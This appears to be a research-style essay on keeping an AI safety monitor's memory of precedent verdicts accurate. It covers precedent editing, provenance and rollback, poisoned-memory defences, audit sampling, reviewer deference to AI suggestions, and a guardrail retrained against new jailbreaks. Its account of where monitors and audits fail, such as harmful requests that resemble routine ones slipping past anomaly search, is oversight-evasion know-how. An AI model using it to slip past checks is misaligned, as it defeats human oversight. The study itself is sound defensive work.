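Long before language models, research on classifiers that copy the label of the most similar stored case produced several ways to clean a memory. The simplest comes from Wilson (1972), *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*. This method compares each stored case's label with the majority label of its three nearest neighbours among the other cases. After checking every case, it deletes all those whose label differs from their neighbours' majority. New cases then take the label of the nearest remaining case.

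Wilson calculated how well this works with an unlimited number of stored cases. In one example, the best possible classifier would make two or three mistakes per hundred cases, and a classifier using the edited memory would make only about a tenth more. But he was considering labels supplied by people, for tasks such as reading handwriting.

The effect on a monitor's memory depends on how many of the precedents are wrong. Suppose a share m of one kind is wrong, scattered at random, and let g(m) = 3m² − 2m³ again be the chance that most of three neighbours are wrong. After editing, the wrong share is

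m g(m) / [m g(m) + (1 − m) g(1 − m)].

Editing reduces the share of wrong entries in the memory from 20% to about 3%, or from 30% to 11%. But if 70% of the entries are wrong to begin with, editing raises that share to 89%.

Editing can delete a correct precedent. In a small example, the retailer's memory holds five precedents for uploads to strangers' accounts, all of which the monitor should have blocked. Four are labelled "allow", and the fifth is labelled "block" because a manager corrected it. The corrected precedent's three nearest neighbours are all labelled "allow", so editing deletes it. Each wrong precedent has at most one "block" among its three nearest neighbours, so editing keeps all four. The share of wrong precedents rises from 80% to 100%.

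If the manager had corrected four of the five, the same procedure would have deleted the remaining mistake instead. Corrections are therefore safer in batches, and the system should exempt human-checked precedents from automatic deletion. Editing can also remove the record of a correctly blocked theft if it is surrounded by records of routine uploads, even if every precedent in the memory is right.

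### Judging precedents by what they predict

Another approach is to track how well each precedent predicts later cases. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) introduces an algorithm called IB3 that does this, storing only the cases it misclassifies. A stored case can influence decisions only once its accuracy is significantly higher than the overall frequency of its label, and IB3 deletes the case if its accuracy is significantly lower. IB3 requires 90% confidence to accept a case but only 75% to delete one.

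IB3 compares a stored case's accuracy with how often its label occurs, so that a case isn't accepted just because its label is common. In one test, IB3 accepted a stored case after about 120 training cases because it was right on 46% of its predictions, while its label applied to only 12% of all cases. By a standard formula, the lower end of a 90% confidence interval after n correct predictions and no mistakes is about n/(n + 2.7). If "allow" is the right verdict 95% of the time and "block" the other 5%, an "allow" precedent would need more than 50 correct predictions in a row for that lower end to pass 95%, while a "block" precedent would pass 5% after one.

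IB3 was most useful on noisy data. On a set of Hungarian heart-disease records, storing every case gave an accuracy of 58.7%, while IB3 reached 80.5% and kept only 7.5% of the cases. A monitor could adopt IB3's waiting period by scoring new precedents in the background before showing them to the model. A precedent would then have no influence on the verdicts used to score it.

But IB3 learns the true label of every later case, and Aha and colleagues assume that the cases around a mislabelled one nearly always have a different label. Neither condition holds for a monitor's systematic errors. If the monitor scores precedents by its own later verdicts, a wrong "allow" scores higher each time the monitor repeats the mistake. Xiong and colleagues tested an intrusion detector that became less accurate when a weak evaluator decided which precedents to delete. IB3 also can't distinguish a mistake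 from a rare but genuine exception.

Delany and Cunningham's blame-based method for spam filters looks for stored emails that caused other emails to be misclassified, starting with the one that contributed to the most mistakes. It deletes that email if the filter can still correctly classify the messages the email had helped with, then moves on to the next. Wilson's method would delete a correct "block" because it disagrees with its neighbours, whereas this one would delete the neighbours that cause the monitor to misclassify that case. For the retailer, that could mean removing some of the hundreds of near-identical routine uploads that crowd out the one precedent about a theft. This method also requires someone to know which verdicts were mistakes.

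Deletion can also leave gaps. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) describes a method for shrinking memories that have grown too large to search efficiently, while trying to preserve the range of problems they can solve. The method classifies cases by the range of problems they cover and whether other cases could replace them, then deletes redundant cases first and irreplaceable ones last. A monitor with a full memory could use it to delete its 300th example of a routine upload before its only example of a theft.

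That method protects unusual cases, including some that are mistakes. A single false alarm among hundreds of routine uploads may look irreplaceable because no neighbour would produce the same verdict. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* reports that the method is sensitive to noisy cases. Wilson's method would delete both the false alarm and the rare theft. The operator can't tell the two apart from the arrangement of the precedents, and so needs evidence about what actually happened.

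### Following a mistake through its descendants

When a reviewer finds a mistake, a record of which precedents influenced which verdicts can show which other verdicts to check. Leake and Whitehead (2007), in *Case Provenance*, proposed storing this information with every case. They illustrate the need for it with a system that decides loan applications by copying the nearest past decision. It starts with two cases: a refusal for an income of $40,000 and an approval for $125,000. Applicants with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 then arrive in that order. Each is closest to the previous refusal, so the system refuses all three. If they arrive in the reverse order, it approves the applicants with $100,000 and $80,000.

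Provenance records show that the refusal at $100,000 was based on the one at $80,000, which was based on the one at $60,000. If a loan officer overturns the $60,000 decision, the system can also reconsider the other two.

Leake and Whitehead tested this idea on estimates of house prices and the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The system started with 100 correct cases and made each new estimate by adjusting the answer from the most similar stored case. After every estimate, a simulated expert corrected one randomly chosen case. The best ways of passing the correction to related cases reduced the average error by 12% to 17%, compared with changing only the corrected case. Updating a case's descendants worked better than updating its ancestors, because a case can have many children but only one parent.

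Provenance also helped the system choose which cases the expert should check. In another test, the expert corrected the case the most steps away from a known correct answer. Choosing cases this way left 75% less error than choosing them at random on the abalone data and 82% less on the house prices.

Those gains may not carry over to monitors. The price estimates got gradually worse with each crude adjustment, so a long chain was a good sign of a large error. A verdict doesn't become slightly more wrong each time a monitor copies it, and the first step may already be a mistake. Correcting descendants is also harder for a monitor. The system could recalculate a price from the corrected one, but an email the monitor allowed because of a wrong precedent may still have been harmless. Reversing every descendant would create new mistakes, so the monitor or a person has to judge each one again.

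Leake and Whitehead also point out that a correct case can be a bad precedent. A buyer might pay too much for a house because it is near the family's babysitter. The recorded price is accurate, but it makes estimates for similar houses too high. Leake and Whitehead suggest adding a note about how to use such a case. The retailer could keep its routine upload as a precedent, with a note that the verdict applies only to the firm's own account.

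### Lineage records and rollback

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a modern version of provenance for language-model agents. Each memory entry records its author, time, source and the earlier entries that influenced it. A digital signature makes any change to these details detectable. A log keeps a trace of every entry, including deleted ones, and can be added to but not changed unnoticed.

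Signatures alone don't stop a false claim from spreading through summaries. If an agent reads a malicious web page and writes a summary, the summary has the agent's valid signature. The system gives each link between entries a weight that estimates how much the older entry influenced the newer one. To set the weights, it can treat all links equally, ask a second language model, or use the attention patterns inside the agent's model. An entry inherits distrust from an outside source if every link on the path between them has a weight above a threshold. The agent can still read a distrusted entry, but may not use it to justify a sensitive action such as a bank transfer.

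In tests with scripted attacks and no live model, this stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped only one. The threshold matters more as chains get longer. If the first link has an estimated weight of 0.9 and each further link has 70% of the weight of the one before, the fifth link has a weight of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would lose track of the source. Ouyang and Hou conclude that chains of five links need a threshold of 0.1 or less.

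A threshold that is too low also makes a monitor's memory harder to repair, because it adds too many entries to the review list. Suppose ten of a memory's 1,000 precedents are wrong, and the memory grows to 10,000 before anyone notices. Each new verdict draws on three precedents, chosen at random. If all three count as parents, about 4,200 entries will be descended from the ten mistakes. If only the most influential one counts, the expected number is about 100. Both figures include the original ten. The shorter list is much easier to review, but it misses any verdict where the system misjudged which precedent mattered most.

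The operator could instead roll back the memory to a copy from before the mistakes. This is simple and needs no lineage, but in this example it would discard 9,000 verdicts, most of which may be sound. The operator can at least use the log to check that the backup is genuine. A compromise is to suspend the suspected descendants so that the search can't return them, then have the monitor judge those cases again without precedents. As with re-deciding precedents at retrieval, this works only if the monitor's own-reading error is low.

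Lineage also can't reveal which precedent was the original mistake. Ouyang and Hou's system treats material from outside as untrusted, but a monitor reads such material constantly, so nearly every precedent could end up untrusted too. If the system exempts the monitor's verdicts, an unintentionally wrong verdict still has a trusted author and a valid signature. The lineage becomes useful once a complaint or a review has identified a wrong verdict.

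### Weakening or correcting a precedent instead of deleting it

Other repair methods avoid outright deletion, so a mistaken repair does less damage. DREAM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, gives every memory entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight during retrieval. From time to time, the system adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measures how stable the entry is. It becomes suspicious of entries that score far below average. In each repair cycle, the weight of a suspicious entry changes from w to

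w × e^(−λ),

where λ is larger for more suspicious entries and smaller for those that have proved useful. If λ is 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.37 after ten cycles, and a precedent with a similarity of 0.95 then ranks as if it had 0.35. Entries that look stable and useful regain their weight.

DREAM cut the attack success rate by more than 95% against one type of planted record. But it assumes that only a small share of the records are bad and that they respond abnormally to noise. The embedding represents the stored query, not the answer, so a right and a wrong verdict on the same case would get identical stability scores. Only the usefulness signal could separate them, and for a monitor that signal again depends on knowing which verdicts were right.

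Keeping the mistake and attaching the correction may be more informative. Yin and Leake (2026) tested this in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, using school-level questions in history, science and maths. The system told the model whether each answer was right. When an answer was wrong, the model explained the mistake, and the system stored the question, wrong answer, feedback and explanation together. For each new question, the system retrieved the most similar record.

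Accuracy was higher with these records than without them in 14 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and lower in two. Only four of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for Microsoft's phi-4 on maths, where accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.9%. The experiment didn't compare keeping corrected mistakes with deleting them, and the feedback was always accurate.

The retailer's operator could correct the record to show that the monitor allowed the March email, that the recipient turned out to be a stranger, and that the right verdict was "block". The monitor would then retrieve a warning the next time it checked a suspicious request. If the operator deleted the case instead, the search would return only the contractor emails, which is how the first mistake happened. Someone who knows the facts should write the explanation, because a monitor that misjudged the email may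 also misjudge why its verdict was wrong.

### Testing whether a repair lasts

There is little evidence about how well any of these methods removes an error that has spread through a language model's memory. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on agents that update their own memories, tools or weights. Most of the defences they reviewed control what enters a memory, what the agent retrieves, or what it may do next. They found little work on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad entry, or on testing an agent again after it resumes learning.

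Chen, Feng and colleagues note that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because one success proves that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place where the error could still have an effect. Blocking one harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone. They recommend tracking the affected entries, and any entries derived from them, to see whether the error returns once the agent starts learning again.

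A test run immediately after the repair could mislead, as the earlier majority-of-three model shows. Suppose the retailer removes every wrong precedent about outside uploads and keeps 100 correct ones. The monitor has an own-reading error of 70% on these cases and gives precedents a weight of 0.5. Its error rate falls to 35% straight after the repair, but its new mistakes enter the memory, and by the time the memory holds about 1,900 precedents, half of them are wrong. The share keeps rising towards 80%, where it would have settled without the repair. To prevent this, the retailer would also have to either reduce the own-reading error or keep correcting new verdicts before the system stores them. It could perhaps reduce the own-reading error by stating in the policy that the monitor must check who owns the destination account.

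## What human audit can and cannot catch

Most of the gates and repairs in the last two sections depend on a person noticing that a verdict was wrong. People notice some mistakes much more easily than others, and this affects how their corrections change the memory.

### Complaints come from one side

Employees complain about blocked emails, while leaks often go unnoticed. Suppose the furniture retailer's memory holds 100 wrong "block" verdicts and 100 wrong "allow" verdicts. The operator corrects 40 of the wrong blocks after complaints, but discovers and corrects only two of the wrong allows. The memory now holds 60 wrong blocks and 98 wrong allows, and the 40 corrected blocks have become precedents for allowing emails. Although every correction was right, together they make the monitor more lenient. A system such as *LiSA*, which learns from mistakes that users report, could become more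 lenient in the same way.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about one appeal in nine succeeded. There is no matching count of accounts that broke the rules and stayed open, because only banned users appeal.

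Complaints can still provide a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each successful appeal is a removal the platform itself now considers wrong. If R removals were reversed and a share ε of those reversals were unjustified, for example because the platform was being generous, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε)R.

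In one example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified. Justified reversals give a minimum number of wrong removals, which is lower but still valid when few people appeal. Confirmed reports of harmful items similarly give a minimum number of misses. Neither count shows that a system is working well, and a platform could reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals.

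*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the underlying difficulty using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

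*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) studied the same problem in spam filters. If users never check their spam folder, the filter gets labels only for the mail it delivered. This can severely impair simple learning algorithms that update after each mistake. The study found that algorithms that choose more carefully which messages to get labels for could do well with fewer labels.

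A monitor's operator mostly lacks feedback on the actions the monitor allowed, but can get it by reviewing them, since they have already happened. A spam filter's operator lacks feedback on blocked mail and has to deliver some of it to get any. The monitor's operator must pick some of the cases for review at random from everything the monitor allowed, because any other selection depends on the monitor's own judgment or on who happened to complain.

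### What 300 random checks can do

Suppose the memory holds 10,000 "allow" verdicts and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who recognises every mistake checks 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If 100 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 at random will find three mistakes on average and leave 97 in the memory. The audit is useful for estimating the error rate. Finding no mistakes would suggest a rate below about 1%, and finding three would put it between 0.2% and 2.9%. But auditing is an impractical way to clean the memory, because finding half the mistakes would take 5,000 checks, or 250 hours at three minutes each, compared with 15 hours for 300 checks. The audit also covers only 3% of the verdicts, less than the 9.3% needed to escape the bad resting point in the earlier model.

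An audit can remove more mistakes if each one found leads to a search of its neighbours and descendants. If 80 of the 100 mistakes come from one misreading, the audit has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Assuming the search then uncovers the rest of the 80, the audit removes about 74 mistakes on average. If the 80 come from four separate misreadings of 20 cases each, the average falls to 37. If no two mistakes are related, the average stays at three.

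Random audits also tend to miss rare kinds of case. If the memory holds only 40 verdicts about some kind of action, there is a 30% chance that the 300 audited verdicts will include none of them. Stratified sampling fixes this by drawing a few cases from every kind. A few can be enough when the monitor has a systematic error. If 60% of the verdicts on one kind of case are wrong, three checks will find a mistake 94% of the time.

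A sample of allowed actions can't show what share of harmful actions the monitor catches. If the monitor misses 100 harmful actions, its catch rate is 50% if it correctly blocked 100 others, and about 99% if it correctly blocked 10,000. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) makes a related point about online platforms, that a sample drawn after moderation reflects what users see but leaves out what the platform has already filtered. The retailer would need to sample blocked actions too, or draw its sample before the monitor acts.

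### Choosing which verdicts to check

Reviewers find more mistakes per hour if they look where mistakes are likely, or where they would do the most damage.

| Which verdicts to check | What this finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | The overall error rate | Most individual mistakes |
| Those with the lowest confidence | Borderline cases | Confident mistakes, including many systematic ones |
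| Those retrieved most often | Mistakes that influence many later verdicts | Mistakes about rare actions, and recent mistakes |
| Those that change when the memory is off | Mistakes copied from precedents | Mistakes the monitor also makes unaided |

In the last option, the system judges each stored case again without precedents and sends the reviewer those where the answer differs. The chance of exposing a wrong verdict is roughly one minus the monitor's error rate without precedents. If that rate is 5% for a given kind of case, the check exposes about 95% of the mistakes, but if it is 70%, the check exposes only about 30%. The check also flags cases where good precedents prevented a mistake, so a person still has to decide which answer was right.

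A targeted audit gives a misleading error rate unless the operator corrects for how the cases were chosen. Suppose a monitor makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, and 50 of those mistakes are among the 1,000 verdicts with low confidence. A reviewer checks 200 of the low-confidence verdicts and 100 of the other 9,000. On average, this finds ten or eleven mistakes, while a random sample of 300 would find three. But dividing the mistakes found by 300 gives an error rate of about 3.5%, when the true rate is 1%.

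The correction is to count each mistake found as 1/q mistakes, where q was the chance of checking that case. Low-confidence verdicts had a one in five chance of being checked, so each mistake found there counts as five, while each mistake found among the others counts as 90 because their chance was one in 90. The estimate then averages 50 + 50 = 100, which is correct. Its standard deviation is 68 mistakes, compared with 57 for a plain random sample, because it depends heavily on whether the reviewer finds zero, one or two mistakes in the larger group. The weighting works only if every verdict has some chance of being checked.

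*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that corrects for uneven checking. A model scores posts for low quality, passes those with low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers check the escalated posts by default but only a sample of the passed ones, so the system records with each label how likely the post was to be checked. Suppose reviewers find 800 bad posts among those escalated and four more in a 2% sample of those passed. A raw count would suggest that the model misses 0.5% of bad posts. But at a 2% sampling rate, the four represent about 200 bad posts, so the real figure is nearer 20%.

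Gao and colleagues also tested which reviewed posts to use for retraining. They measured the share of bad posts that would be missed if the lowest-scoring half of all posts passed without review. After retraining on a random selection, the model missed 15.6%. After retraining on posts that the previous model had got wrong, it missed 71.9%, which is worse than passing half the posts at random. Over six monthly updates, the model did best when retrained on a controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts. It missed an average of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for random selection and 21.7% with no retraining.

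Those experiments changed a model's weights, and a memory might react differently. But they suggest that storing only mistaken verdicts is risky. An audit also confirms many correct verdicts, and keeping some of those would help the memory stay representative.

### Two alarms for drift

Audits take time, so an operator also needs a quicker way to detect changes, such as a fixed test set. The retailer could set aside 400 cases with trusted labels, including surface twins, and run the monitor on them every week with its current memory. Since the cases stay the same, a lasting drop in accuracy must come from the monitor or its memory. The system must not store these verdicts, or the monitor would retrieve its own answers the following week.

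A fixed set goes out of date because it contains no examples of new kinds of action. It also loses value if developers adjust the monitor until it passes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend refreshing held-out cases for a similar reason.

The other alarm comes from judging a small random share of live traffic both with and without the memory. Suppose in January the memory changes 30 out of 1,000 verdicts from "block" to "allow" and 25 from "allow" to "block". By June, the numbers are 90 and 20. The memory is making the monitor more lenient, and the operator can see this without any labels. Better behaviour by the agent probably wouldn't set off this alarm, since it would affect both sets of verdicts alike.

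This second alarm is weak where the monitor has a systematic error. In one case from the earlier majority-of-three model, the monitor ended up wrong 80% of the time with its memory and 70% without it, a gap of only 10 percentage points despite the high error rate. A test set with a few trusted cases of that kind would reveal the problem at once.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

All the audit figures above depend on the reviewer recognising mistakes, which can be much less likely when the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict first. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among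 inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

If the retailer's reviewer recognised only 20% of wrong "allow" verdicts, the audit of 300 would find an average of 0.6 mistakes instead of three, which gives an average estimated error rate of 0.2%. More than half of such audits would find no mistakes.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score rises when the people checking it see its suggestions. They had 410 people label quotes from community conversations by theme. When people worked unaided, their majority labels included 40% of the ones GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. The suggestions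 made people more confident but didn't save time. The participants were crowdworkers on a task with several plausible answers, so experts applying a clear policy might be less influenced.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in the US Military Academy sample and 3.9% in the general public sample. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing court cases tended to rely too much on incorrect recommendations, but the differences were small.

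The case for blind review is that it removes this influence. The reviewer sees the action and the policy, and decides before seeing the monitor's verdict, its rationale or the precedents it used. This is especially important when the monitor reuses decisions stored in memory, because operators have good reason to protect human-checked precedents from deletion. If a reviewer goes along with a wrong verdict, the monitor's mistake is protected too.

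Blind review also has a drawback, since reviewers may flag fewer errors when they can't see the AI's findings. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for errors in how the product looked. Those who could see an AI judge's findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One person who reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, marked 57% with the findings and 19% without them.

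Deference probably explains some of that gap. The reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled blind. However, the ads may have contained more defects than that set, and unaided reviewers also overlook real defects. Without the findings, the person who did both reviews spent a median of 4.4 minutes per ad on the first 20 ads and 1.5 on the last 20, while the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% to 12%. There was no such decline when that person had the findings.

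Fading attention would be a serious problem in an audit where 297 of 300 cases are fine. The retailer could keep sessions short and mix in cases whose answers it already knows. If the reviewer catches only 15 of 20 planted mistakes, the true error rate is probably about a third higher than the rate measured in the audit.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) similarly objects that blind labelling leaves the expert without support. One compromise is to record the reviewer's blind decision, then reveal the monitor's reasoning and let the reviewer reconsider. The blind decisions would be used to calculate the error rate, and the reconsidered ones would go into the memory. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) takes a milder precaution by showing reviewers the AI's suggested label but requiring them to choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve"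 or "reject".

Blind review doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstands the policy in the same way as the monitor. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta warn that an audit then fails silently, because its margin of error covers only sampling error. Blind review also doesn't help if the deciding fact is missing from the record. A reviewer who reads the same polite email as the monitor may well allow it too, unless somebody checks whether the recipient is really a contractor.

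### A guardrail updated from live traffic

One company has reduced human involvement to a couple of hours per update. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security firm Sangfor updates its guardrail, a small language model that screens conversations with other AI systems. The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and no memory of precedents, so each update retrains its weights:

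1. A human security team confirms that the guardrail is failing on a new harmful topic or a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get past safeguards). The team describes the failure and supplies at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. Another AI agent checks the labels. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
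4. The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using everything it has kept from this and earlier rounds.

The new version goes live if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it comes close, it gets another round of training. If it scores below 90, the system writes new examples, and people take over after a second failure. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process it replaced.

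Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats in detail. The average F1 score on these rose from 58 to 98, while the average on six general safety benchmarks rose from 85 to 87.

The original guardrail's errors were strongly one-sided, and the direction depended on the threat. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, but flagged 67% of harmless role-play. After the relevant updates, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and flagged 2% of the harmless role-play. If the original guardrail had stored its verdicts as precedents, those precedents would have been too lenient on gambling and too strict on role-play.

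Several features keep the guardrail from learning its own mistakes. Its verdicts help decide which examples to train on, but the labels follow a boundary between harmful and harmless that people have confirmed. Ming and colleagues kept this human confirmation to make the loop harder to poison. Every version also starts again from the base model, so the company can discard a bad round completely.

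Discovery is the weak point, because the 14 out of 15 figure counts only threats that somebody noticed. The team learns of new jailbreaks from clients, its own attack exercises and published research. It learns of new harmful topics mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. To find topics that nobody has reported, the system measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and shows the team any group of 30 or more.

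That search can reveal an unfamiliar subject, but not a harmful request that closely resembles harmless training examples, so it would miss the retailer's disguised upload. A random audit of allowed cases might find the upload, but only if the reviewer checked who owned the destination account.
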